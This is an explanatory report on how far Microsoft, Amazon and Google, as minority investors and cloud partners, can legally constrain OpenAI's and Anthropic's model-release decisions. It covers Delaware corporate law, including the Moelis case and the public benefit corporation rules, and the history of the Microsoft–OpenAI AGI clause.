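# Can a Minority Investor or Partner Constrain a Frontier AI Developer's Release Decisions?

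## What are these partnerships, and what does a release decision consist of?

Frontier AI developers train the most capable AI models. This report mainly concerns two of them, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Training and running such models takes enormous computing power, and both developers rent much of theirs over the internet (the "cloud") from data centres run by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These three companies also invest in the developers and sell the developers' models to businesses. None of them owns a majority of either developer.

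How much say such a partner has over a new model depends on which part of the release is in question and what kind of right the partner holds. A model reaches the public in stages and through several channels. A right to be consulted before a decision is also much weaker than a right to block it.

### The five partnerships

Microsoft made the first of these investments, $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and for years it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By April 2026, when the two companies loosened their agreement, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest shareholder, with a stake worth $135 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. Amazon and Google both began investing in Anthropic in 2023. Staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator, examined these three partnerships in a January 2025 study. By then, the three investors had put in more than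 $20 billion in total.

Two newer ties link companies across the earlier pairs. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 (Fortune, 2026). A year later, it was among the buyers in a $26 billion private placement, a sale of shares to chosen business partners (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Amazon has a $50 billion arrangement with OpenAI.

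Anthropic's rows in the table are fuller because it had to publish a great deal to sell shares to the public for the first time, in its November 2026 initial public offering (IPO). The sums that Amazon and Google had invested by October come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Their stakes after the offering come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* adds that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer, who would attend board meetings without a vote.

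| Partnership | Began | Money | Stake | Votes and board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 2019 | $1 billion at first, more later | Worth $135 billion in April 2026 | – |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 2023 | About $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more on conditions | 14.7% | No votes, no board seat, no observer |
| Google–Anthropic | 2023 | About $23 billion by October 2026, then $10 billion at the IPO | 13.7% | No votes |
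| Microsoft–Anthropic | 2025 | $5 billion commitment, plus part of the $26 billion placement | Undisclosed, evidently under 5% | No votes on the placement shares |
| Amazon–OpenAI | By April 2026 | $50 billion arrangement | – | – |

The dashes are all for OpenAI, because its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is confidential. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI submitted it confidentially in June 2026. Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is missing because the prospectus names only selling shareholders and holders of more than 5%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* found only Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, above that threshold. The shares in the placement belong to a non-voting class, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven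 Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

### Investor, supplier, distributor and rival

In its filing, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon is all of these at once. It owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, for which Anthropic has promised to pay at least $110 billion by April 2036. If Anthropic uses less than that, it owes the difference, and according to NDTV Profit it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement. Amazon sells Claude to its own cloud customers through its Bedrock service, where it bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. It also develops AI models that compete with Claude.

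Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to a company filing reported by Hindustan Times. In the filing, Anthropic warns that the cloud companies could favour their own models, and that moving its work to other suppliers would be slow and expensive. Partners also learn more than an ordinary shareholder would. The FTC lists models, development methods and customers' usage among the information they can receive, and one partner described what it received as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

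These roles create different incentives when a model is nearly ready. A shareholder that also keeps a fee on every sale gains from an early release. The owner of a competing model may gain from a late one. A company that offers the model to its own customers risks its reputation if the model does harm, so it has a reason to ask for more testing. These are inferences, and none of these incentives gives a partner a right over the release, but they mean that the size of a partner's stake is not enough to predict its attitude to a release. Partners also depend on the developer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, valued the two companies' holdings at over $300 billion at the offering price, and Amazon has built a data centre campus for training and running Anthropic's models. A partner in that position would hurt itself by cutting the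 developer off.

### The steps of a release

People speak of the day a model "came out", but a release is really a string of decisions:

1. Finishing training. The developer ends the main training run and has a working model.
2. Testing. Its staff, and sometimes outsiders, measure what the model can do, how it misbehaves and how easily a user could turn it to harm.
3. Safety sign-off. Someone with the authority to do so decides that the model meets the safety conditions for release, perhaps with restrictions.
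4. Limited access. A few selected organisations get the model before, or instead of, the general public.
5. The developer's own product. The model appears in an application such as ChatGPT or Claude.
6. The programmers' interface (API). Other companies can now write software that sends requests to the model and uses its answers.
7. The partner's cloud. A platform company offers the model to its cloud customers under their existing accounts.
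8. The partner's product. The platform company builds the model into software that it sells under its own name, for instance an office assistant.
9. Withdrawal. The developer or the partner takes the model down, everywhere or in one channel.

The steps follow only a loose order. Steps five to eight can happen on the same day, and a model may never get past step four. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Observer describes as two variants of the same underlying model. Mythos went only to vetted organisations, through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. So Anthropic made two different release decisions about one finished model.

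Different parties can control different steps. The developer ordinarily controls the first six, though a supplier that delivers chips late can delay the end of training even if it has no rights over the model. A contract can give the safety sign-off to the developer alone or to a joint body. Steps seven and eight cannot happen without the partner, because it runs its own cloud and products. Contracts can also set the sequence. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI may sell through any cloud, but its products must launch on Microsoft's Azure first. Such a term affects when Amazon's customers get a product, but it does not necessarily give Microsoft any say in judging whether the product is safe.

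Withdrawal also divides into separate steps. A partner that removes a model from its own catalogue ends only step seven. If the developer withdraws a model from its own application, copies may keep running on the partner's machines until someone with authority over those machines stops them. Who has that authority depends on the contract.

### The powers a partner might hold

Seven powers come up repeatedly. To keep them apart, imagine a developer named Larkspur and a partner, Bexley, which owns a tenth of it.

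- A veto is a right to stop an action by withholding consent. Larkspur wants to release a model on Monday, Bexley says no, and the contract obliges Larkspur to wait.
- A right to compel is a right to require the developer to release a model or hand it over. Larkspur would rather hold the model back, but it must deliver it to Bexley by the date in the contract.
- A consultation right is a right to hear of a decision beforehand and to comment on it. Larkspur briefs Bexley a week ahead, listens to its objections and releases the model anyway.
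- A right to information entitles the partner to facts and nothing more. Bexley receives the safety test results, and Larkspur need not ask what it thinks of them.
- A licence is permission to use the developer's models, code or research methods. Bexley already has a copy of the model and may build it into its office software without asking again.
- A right to refuse to carry a model lets the partner keep it off its own cloud or out of its own products. Bexley leaves the model out of its catalogue, and Larkspur sells it from its own website.
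- Exit means leaving: selling the shares, ending the funding or letting a supply contract lapse. Bexley dislikes the release, sells its tenth of Larkspur and does not renew.

On paper, only the veto and the right to compel let a partner override the developer. In practice, the other powers can come close, depending on their terms and the developer's alternatives. A right to refuse to carry a model is weak when the developer can choose among three clouds, but it is nearly a veto over cloud sales when the developer may use only one. That was roughly OpenAI's position while Microsoft had the exclusive right to host its models. Similarly, a licence limited to models already on sale leaves the developer in control of timing, but one that covers unreleased models may let the partner ship a model the developer has decided to keep back.

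According to Asianet Newsable, Amazon must keep its Anthropic shares for between six months and a year after the IPO, so it cannot exit quickly. It can hold back part of its promised funding if Anthropic misses certain targets, but NDTV Profit describes those as targets for computing capacity, which don't depend on whether Amazon approves of a particular model.

The FTC found "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" in the three older partnerships, so at least some of these powers exist in real contracts. Its published summary does not identify which partner holds which rights.

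### Boards, shares and public benefit corporations

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and oversees the managers, who run the business from day to day. Shareholders elect directors and vote on certain large matters, but not ordinarily on products, so a release decision belongs to the managers and, above them, the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. A minority stake has less than half of the votes. It can still give its holder influence if the other votes are spread among thousands of small holders, or if a separate contract grants the holder special rights. A minority holder cannot win a contested vote alone if someone else has a secure majority.

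Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, which gives them a share in the company's value but no vote except where the law requires one. The general public's shares do have votes, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that together they carry only 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC). According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Delaware law therefore requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors legal room to delay a profitable model, but it doesn't oblige them to delay any particular one or give an outside partner a say in the decision.

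### How far to trust the evidence

The best evidence of a partner's rights is the text of the contract. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, among them financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business and Google. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of them blacked out, including the revenue targets on which Google's funding depends. US rules let a company redact information that it treats as confidential and that is not material, which means roughly that it would not matter to a reasonable investor. It would be hard to argue that a partner's right to block new models is immaterial, so if no such right appears in the visible text, that is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that none exists. The prospectus is also trustworthy, since investors can sue over material falsehoods in it. A press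 announcement about a private contract is weaker evidence, because the companies choose what to mention. For example, when Microsoft and OpenAI capped OpenAI's revenue-share payments, neither said how high the cap was.

Regulators can demand the contracts themselves, which puts them in a better position than any journalist, but their published reports can omit details. The FTC staff aggregated their findings, redacted quotations, and acknowledged that the study was too narrow for a full legal analysis.

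Court records and sworn testimony come next. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a for-profit company went to trial in April 2026. He also accused Microsoft of aiding a breach of trust. Witnesses face cross-examination and penalties for lying, but they have a side to defend and may be recalling events from years before. Court documents have proved reliable on at least one point. Fortune relied on them in June 2026 for a 15% ceiling on Google's stake in Anthropic, and the filing in October put it at 14.99%.

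Press reports conflict on the size and timing of these investments. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic so far, while Hindustan Times reports about $18 billion, though both used the same public filing. An already paid $5 billion instalment of Amazon's newer commitment would explain the difference, but neither report confirms one. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) dates a $10 billion Google investment to 2024, while Fortune dates it to April 2026. Fortune is probably right because it was writing within weeks of the event.

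Unnamed sources are harder to check. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said of the April agreement, in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. That person may well have been accurate, but also had good reason to make the bargain look good. Such reports are most useful as evidence that a dispute existed, and much less useful for establishing the wording of a clause.

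Executives' promises, however sincere, are among the weakest evidence of whether a partner can constrain a release. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems and "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. He was stating how Anthropic intends to behave, which doesn't settle what a partner could lawfully demand.

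Without a text or a witness, we can only infer a partner's power from events, and such inferences are unreliable. If a developer delays a model and no partner objects in public, the partner may have lacked the power to object, agreed with the delay, or argued against it in private and lost.

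## What legal means does a minority investor have to bind a developer?

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company, so Delaware law determines most of what an investor can decide at either company. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company's business, or directs the people who do, unless the corporation law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate, usually called the charter, is the founding document that a company files with the state. Releasing a model is part of the company's business, so an investor has no say over it by default.

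A minority investor can try to bind a developer through votes, board seats, consent rights in the charter, stockholder agreements with the company, or ordinary commercial contracts. Some of these cannot constrain a release decision. The others differ in what happens if the developer ignores them. A court may order the company to act or not to act (an injunction) or make it pay for the loss it caused (damages), and a contract may let the injured party end it (termination).

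### Votes

Holders of a majority of the votes can usually elect and remove directors. The board is responsible for business plans and strategy, according to the State of Delaware's guide to its corporation law.

Stockholders cannot get around this by voting on the product themselves. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024), a judge on the Delaware court that hears corporate disputes, the Court of Chancery, reviewed the earlier cases. In one, the state's Supreme Court held that stockholders may pass bylaws on how a board makes its decisions, but not bylaws that dictate those decisions. In another, holders of a majority of the votes passed a bylaw that let them dismiss the chief executive, and then dismissed him. The court held that they had no power to do so. So even a majority holder who wants a model released has to replace the directors and hope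 that the new ones agree.

A minority holder can block a proposal alone only if the other holders don't have enough votes to pass it. Suppose Bexley, the partner of the imaginary developer Larkspur, now holds 27% of the votes. The other holders have 73%, which is enough to pass a proposal that needs a simple majority (just over 50%) or two-thirds (66.7%), but not one that needs 75%. This assumes that the threshold counts all the votes in existence. If it counts only votes cast, Bexley can block more when turnout is low. For example, if holders of 80% of the votes take part, including Bexley, its 27 points make up 33.75% of the votes cast, just enough to defeat a two-thirds vote.

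A minority investor can block an act if the charter requires the consent of a class of stock that the investor controls. Suppose Larkspur may not merge unless the holders of its Series B shares agree, and Bexley owns all of Series B. Bexley can then stop any merger, whether its shares carry 27% of the total vote or 2%. Microsoft, a minority holder, can block mergers of OpenAI. But a class can block only the acts for which the charter requires its consent, so a power over mergers gives Bexley no power over Larkspur's next model. If Larkspur went ahead with an act that required Bexley's consent without getting it, Bexley could ask a court to stop it.

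Amazon and Google's combined stake in Anthropic is larger than Bexley's in this example, but it carries no votes, so they could not use it to block even a 75% vote of the general stockholders.

### Board seats and observers

A charter can give a class of stock the right to elect one or more directors and give those directors more votes than their colleagues. The board normally acts by a majority of the directors present, though the charter or bylaws can require a larger one. One Bexley director on a board of seven has one vote in seven on a release, but could block any release if Larkspur's charter required the board to approve every release unanimously.

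However, she would not be free to vote as Bexley wished, because a director owes loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders as a whole. If she held back a model to protect a competing Bexley product, she would risk a lawsuit for breach of loyalty. Bexley would still have some influence over her, because only the class that elected a director can remove her without cause.

Section 141 contains no rules on board observers, so their rights come from contract. Because observers have no vote, those rights amount to receiving information or, at best, being consulted. If Larkspur shut Bexley's observer out of the meeting that approved a release, Bexley could sue for breach of contract, but the approval would probably stand.

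### Consent rights in the charter

The firmest way to give a minority investor a veto over releases is to write it into the charter, because section 141(a) expressly allows this. Laster describes how a board that already has authority to create new preferred stock could issue a single "golden share" with consent rights, whose terms then become part of the charter. Larkspur could issue Bexley a share whose terms forbid Larkspur to release any model above a certain size without Bexley's written consent. If Larkspur tried to release one anyway, Bexley would ask for an injunction.

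A charter cannot override the mandatory parts of Delaware law, such as a stockholder's right to inspect the company's books, and Laster notes that some restrictions on a board might be invalid even in a charter. A charter is also publicly filed, so it is a poor place for a veto that the parties want to keep private.

### Stockholder agreements and the Moelis case

Partly for that reason, companies and investors often put such terms in a separate contract. The issue in Moelis was whether they could lawfully do so.

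Ken Moelis founded an investment bank and took it public in 2014. The day before its shares began trading, he and the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written approval before taking any of eighteen kinds of action. These included adopting the annual budget, appointing or removing senior officers, borrowing more than $20 million, entering a new line of business that required more than $20 million, and changing the company's name. He could also name a majority of the directors. A pension fund that held shares sued in 2023. By the time of the judgment, his voting power had fallen to 40.4%, from 96.8% after the offering, but his contractual rights had not changed.

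The company argued in its defence that every contract limits a board. A firm that agrees to buy from only one supplier, for example, cannot buy from another, and nobody thinks that unlawful. The company said that if the court struck down this contract, no contract would be safe.

Laster answered with a test in two steps. A court asks whether the term belongs to the company's internal government or to a commercial deal with an outsider. If it is internal, the court asks whether it takes away, in a substantial way, the directors' freedom to use their own judgment. He listed signs that a term is internal:

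- the other party is an officer, director or stockholder and not a supplier or customer;
- the restriction does not protect any underlying trade;
- the natural remedy is an injunction;
- the company cannot end the agreement.

In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on Ken Moelis's stockholder agreement with his investment bank, Moelis & Company. He held that the agreement's eighteen approval rights, taken together, violated section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, as did several of its terms on the board's make-up. He left open whether a shorter list of approval rights would have been valid, and pointed out that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted through the company's charter.

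The ruling cast doubt on a great many existing agreements, and the Delaware legislature responded quickly, as Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* recounts. Its answer, section 122(18), took effect on 1 August 2024. Under the new text, in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, a company may make a contract with a current or prospective stockholder, "notwithstanding § 141(a)", in which it:

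- promises not to take certain actions;
- promises not to take them without someone's consent;
- promises that it, or other people, will take certain actions.

Section 122(18) covers a right to compel action as well as a right to block it, and the right to compel matters as much for a developer as the veto. Larkspur could agree not to release a model without Bexley's approval, or it could agree to release every finished model within thirty days.

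Such a contract still cannot contradict the charter or include anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. The board's general power to decide the matter does not count as a contradiction, because otherwise the section would have no effect. But a developer could probably protect itself with a charter clause that forbids the company from giving any stockholder a veto over releases. A later agreement granting such a veto would then be unenforceable.

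The law governing the contract determines the remedies. On Laster's reasoning, a court would enforce a pure control right by injunction more readily than a commercial promise, because the loss of a say in decisions is hard to value in money. A stockholder agreement can therefore be nearly as strong as a charter provision.

The new section also doesn't protect every use of such a right. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), section 122(18) rules out only facial challenges, which claim that a term could never operate lawfully. It still allows as-applied challenges, which attack a term's use on one occasion. If Bexley used a valid consent right to hold back a model that threatened Bexley's own product, another Larkspur stockholder could still ask a court to intervene.

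The amendment did not apply to the pending case, so Moelis's company appealed under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late, almost nine years after the signing (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). Delay is a defence only if the disputed terms are "voidable", meaning that they stand until someone challenges them in time, and not if they are "void", meaning that they never had legal effect.

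To decide whether the terms were void or voidable, the court in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* asked whether the company had any lawful way to reach the same result (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026). The company could have amended its charter, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) notes, so the terms were only voidable and the challenge came too late.

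The Supreme Court did not decide whether the eighteen approval rights were valid or address the substance of the new section, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out. So it neither approved nor rejected Laster's two-step test. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) describes a Court of Chancery decision from June, over a hundred pages long, on what the appeal means for other parts of Delaware law. An investor's consent right becomes harder to challenge over time, because other stockholders who want it struck down have to sue early.

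### Commercial contracts

Much of what binds a developer to its partners is ordinary commercial contracts, which companies could make under their general powers without section 122(18). A board that signs a five-year exclusive supply deal is, as the Court of Chancery put it in an earlier case, Sample, using its authority to manage rather than giving it away. A promise to launch on a partner's cloud first, or to deliver each new model by a set date, can constrain a release decision in the same way.

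The usual remedy for breach of a commercial contract is weaker. A court normally awards damages, and a party that wants an injunction has to show that money would not compensate for its loss. In Laster's account, this leaves the company free to act as long as it accepts the consequences. If Larkspur had promised Bexley a model by June and delivered it in October, Bexley would most likely get compensation for four months of lost sales.

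A termination clause that lets Bexley stop supplying computing power if Larkspur releases a model over its objection may make the release ruinous without forbidding it. Delaware judges have considered this problem in two cases about chief executives' employment contracts. They considered whether triggering a clause would cost so much that the board could not really risk it, which would make the clause a restriction in effect.

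A term in a supply contract can still be challenged under section 141(a). In one case, a casino's owner had given an outside manager "uninterrupted control" of its only asset, and the court let a stockholder's challenge proceed. Judges also disagree about whether courts should ask if a contract took too much power from the board. The judge in Sample thought courts should ask only whether the directors had behaved properly in signing it. Laster rejected that view as inconsistent with the other cases.

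Suppose Bexley's cloud contract required its approval for every model Larkspur releases anywhere, even on Larkspur's own website. Bexley could defend a right to approve what runs on its own machines as protection for its business, but a right over all releases looks more like a share in governing the company. Section 122(18) would help Bexley only if it had made the contract in its capacity as a stockholder, so a careful partner would put a veto that broad in a stockholder agreement.

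### Why an investor may want to stay below control

If these rights are available, an investor might be expected to collect as many as it can. One reason for restraint is that Delaware law gives controlling stockholders duties that other stockholders do not have. Amendments of 2025 to section 144 of the Delaware Code set out who counts as one. An investor, together with its affiliates, must meet one of three conditions:

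- it holds a majority of the votes for directors;
- it has the right to put its own choices into a majority of the board's seats, or into seats with a majority of the directors' votes;
- it holds at least a third of the votes and also has the power to manage the company's affairs, so that its position is equivalent to holding a majority.

Investors who act together under an agreement can count as one.

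A controlling stockholder can be liable to the company and the other stockholders for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit. Its dealings with the company can also be challenged in court, which would be a serious problem for a partner with billions of dollars in supply contracts. To protect each deal from challenge, the controller would need approval by a committee of disinterested directors or by a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders. Without either, it would have to defend the deal's fairness in court.

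With 27% of the votes, Bexley is not a controlling stockholder unless it can choose a majority of the directors. That remains true even if it can veto every release, because the third condition requires a third of the votes as well as managerial power. An investor with non-voting stock is even less likely to be a controlling stockholder. At 34%, the same veto could make Bexley one, because the statute doesn't define managerial power. Larkspur's other stockholders could argue that if a company's only business is AI models, whoever approves those models manages the company.

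Even if Bexley stays below the line, stockholders can still sue it for knowingly helping directors breach their duties. The test also applies only to this part of Delaware law. Competition authorities use their own tests, and the UK's "material influence" test can be met with a much smaller stake.

### Can a public benefit corporation refuse to deliver?

OpenAI's for-profit company, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* protects directors who balance profit against other interests in a way that some stockholders dislike. Such a decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

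Suppose Larkspur's tests show that a new model is good at breaking into computer networks. The board studies the results and postpones the release by four months, losing substantial revenue. A stockholder who sued would have to prove that the directors had not informed themselves, had a conflict of interest, or had made a decision no sensible person could accept, which is very hard. But the same standard protects a board that studies the results and releases the model anyway. Courts also defer considerably to directors of ordinary companies, so the PBC form mainly adds explicit permission to give up profit to benefit people outside the company.

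A director with a conflict of interest loses this protection. Owning Larkspur stock is not in itself a conflict, but a director who was also a Bexley executive would be in a much weaker position if they voted to delay a model that competes with Bexley's.

Few people can enforce the balancing duty. Members of the public cannot, even if the model harms them, because directors owe them no duty under the section. Stockholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% of the company was worth around $20 billion, far more than the $2 million alternative. Amazon and Google easily qualify because the rule counts shares, not votes. A stockholder with standing could claim that a release was reckless or that a delay was too costly, but a court would apply the same forgiving standard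 to either claim.

None of this clearly excuses a broken contract. Section 365 concerns directors' duties to the company and its stockholders, but if Larkspur has promised Bexley a model by June, Bexley's claim is against Larkspur itself. PBCs also remain subject to the rest of the corporation law, including the remedies in section 122(18). Laster quotes an earlier ruling that directors' duties do not give them "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts".

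Larkspur could counter that a promise to deliver a dangerous model is unenforceable because directors cannot contract away their duties. The Delaware Supreme Court relied on that principle in 1994 when it refused to enforce a clause in a merger agreement that would have kept Paramount's directors from pursuing a better offer. But section 365 gives directors so much discretion that it will seldom require a delay, and a duty that merely permits delay doesn't conflict with a promise to deliver. The argument would be strongest for a model so dangerous that no sensible board could release it. It would also be stronger if Larkspur's directors had breached their duties in signing the contract and Bexley had knowingly helped them.

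In most cases, the directors could delay at little risk to themselves, but the company would be in breach. If the contract is commercial, the breach will probably cost the company money, and a developer may decide the delay is worth the price. If it is a stockholder agreement, Bexley has a better chance of getting a court to order delivery. Larkspur can avoid both outcomes by negotiating a contract that requires it to deliver only models that have passed its own safety review.

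## When could OpenAI withhold its models from Microsoft?

Until October 2025, OpenAI could cut Microsoft off from its newest models by declaring that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most paid work better than people do. On 28 October 2025, it gave Microsoft a licence to its models and products through 2032, whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. On 27 April 2026, the two companies removed the remaining terms that depended on AGI. Under the terms now public, OpenAI can keep its research methods from Microsoft, and probably models that it uses only internally, but it has no stated right to withhold a commercial model because it considers the model dangerous.

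The companies' announcements describe these terms but leave out most of the definitions. Any contracts attached to OpenAI's registration statement might include those definitions, but the statement is confidential.

### The agreements from 2019 to 2025

On 22 July 2019, OpenAI announced Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. It said it needed a lot of money for computing power, and that building its own product would change its focus. Instead, it planned to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins with this passage. The word "pre-AGI" meant that, from the start, the licence would not cover anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI. OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform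 humans at most economically valuable work".

According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this limit in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft went on to invest much more. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft e OpenAI* dates the next two commitments to March 2021, for up to about €1.8 billion (roughly $2 billion), and January 2023, for about €9 billion (roughly $10 billion). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) says Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023, but The Irish Times dates this to 2019.

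Microsoft (2025) said in January that its contract with OpenAI ran through 2030 and gave it rights to use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in products such as Copilot. OpenAI's API also ran only on Azure, so a business that kept all its systems on Amazon's cloud had to send requests to Azure to build software on OpenAI's models. The companies loosened one term that month to let OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere, but until October Microsoft had the first chance to supply new capacity (a right of first refusal).

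| Term | 2019 to 2022 | 2023 to October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Some "pre-AGI technologies" | Models and infrastructure, for use in Microsoft's products | Models and products, even after AGI; research methods for a shorter time | Models and products; OpenAI is winding down transfers of research methods |
| Exclusivity | Microsoft is preferred partner for sales | API only on Azure; Microsoft is exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 | Exclusive licence, and API only on Azure, both until AGI | None, but products launch first on Azure |
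| Revenue share | Unclear | Each company pays the other, reportedly 20% | Continues until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| End date | AGI | 2030, or AGI if sooner | 2032; for research methods, 2030 or AGI if sooner | 2032 |
| Who declares AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board, with a reported profit test | OpenAI, and an expert panel verifies | No published term depends on it |

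### How the AGI clause worked

According to The Information, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology was safe through 2030, except that OpenAI's board could move to end it by deciding that the AI had developed far enough to outsmart humans.

The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test for AGI. In December 2024 The Information, quoted by Willison, described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to these documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was about $100 billion. The test makes sense for an investor because it would delay any loss of access until Microsoft could expect its full return.

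The test depended on what a system was able to earn, so the companies could have disagreed about it for a long time. If OpenAI had forecast $100 billion in profits and Microsoft $60 billion, accounts could not have proved either company right.

The charter's definition and the profit test could also give different results. A system that outperformed most office workers but cost too much to run for anyone to sell it at a profit might have met the charter's definition and failed the profit test. A cheap system that answered customers' calls for thousands of companies might have passed the profit test without meeting the charter's definition. The reports don't establish whether, once the profit test existed, the board could still have cut Microsoft off under the charter's definition alone.

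It is also unclear how much Microsoft would have lost. Willison describes the clause as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, which seems to include existing models as well as new ones. The 2019 wording suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models but received no new ones. Even that would have been a serious loss, because customers can switch to a better model within months and few would have stayed with an old one.

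The earlier contract also apparently prevented Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, since the companies announced in October 2025 that it could "now independently pursue AGI". This made the threat worse for Microsoft, because it depended on a supplier that might cut it off and had limited freedom to build a replacement.

### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced the new agreement together with its corporate restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which a non-profit foundation still controls. Microsoft's stake in the new company was about 27%, and would have been 32.5% without dilution from recent funding rounds. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) accounts for the stake as an "equity method" investment, which under US accounting rules means that Microsoft has significant influence over OpenAI but does not control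 it. This classification does not give Microsoft rights over any model.

Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This removed a weakness in the old arrangement, which let OpenAI decide when its own obligations ended. The announcement left out who would appoint the experts, what evidence they would see, how long they could take and how the contract defined AGI. Without that definition, it is unclear whether the $100 billion test survived. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged, without describing either.

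The companies said the panel would check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. Nothing in the announcement let the panel or Microsoft start the process. If OpenAI preferred the existing terms, it could therefore build a system that any expert would call AGI without declaring it.

The more important change was to the effects of a verified declaration of AGI. Microsoft would have lost its exclusive licence and Azure's exclusivity over OpenAI's API. The revenue share would have ended, though OpenAI could spread its payments over a longer period. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would also have ended, if they had not already expired in 2030. But Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those that came after AGI.

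Until October 2025, the AGI clause could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology, and The Irish Times still described it that way when it was removed in April 2026. But under the October 2025 deal, AGI could end only Microsoft's exclusivity, its income from OpenAI and its access to OpenAI's research, not its access to the models. Fortune reported that the same deal ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights. This is only partly right, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but the API stayed exclusive to Azure.

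In the October announcement, the only safety condition on Microsoft's access was that its rights to models after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say what counted as appropriate or who would decide. OpenAI might have read the phrase as permission to withhold a model until Microsoft had tested it, while Microsoft might have argued that the filters already in its products were enough.

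A looser limit replaced the ban on Microsoft's own AGI work. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration of AGI, the models would be subject to "compute thresholds", which apparently capped the computing power Microsoft could use for them. The companies said the thresholds were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they can't have limited Microsoft much at first.

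### The end of the clause in April 2026

The agreement lasted six months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause of the new talks was OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach the Azure contract. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

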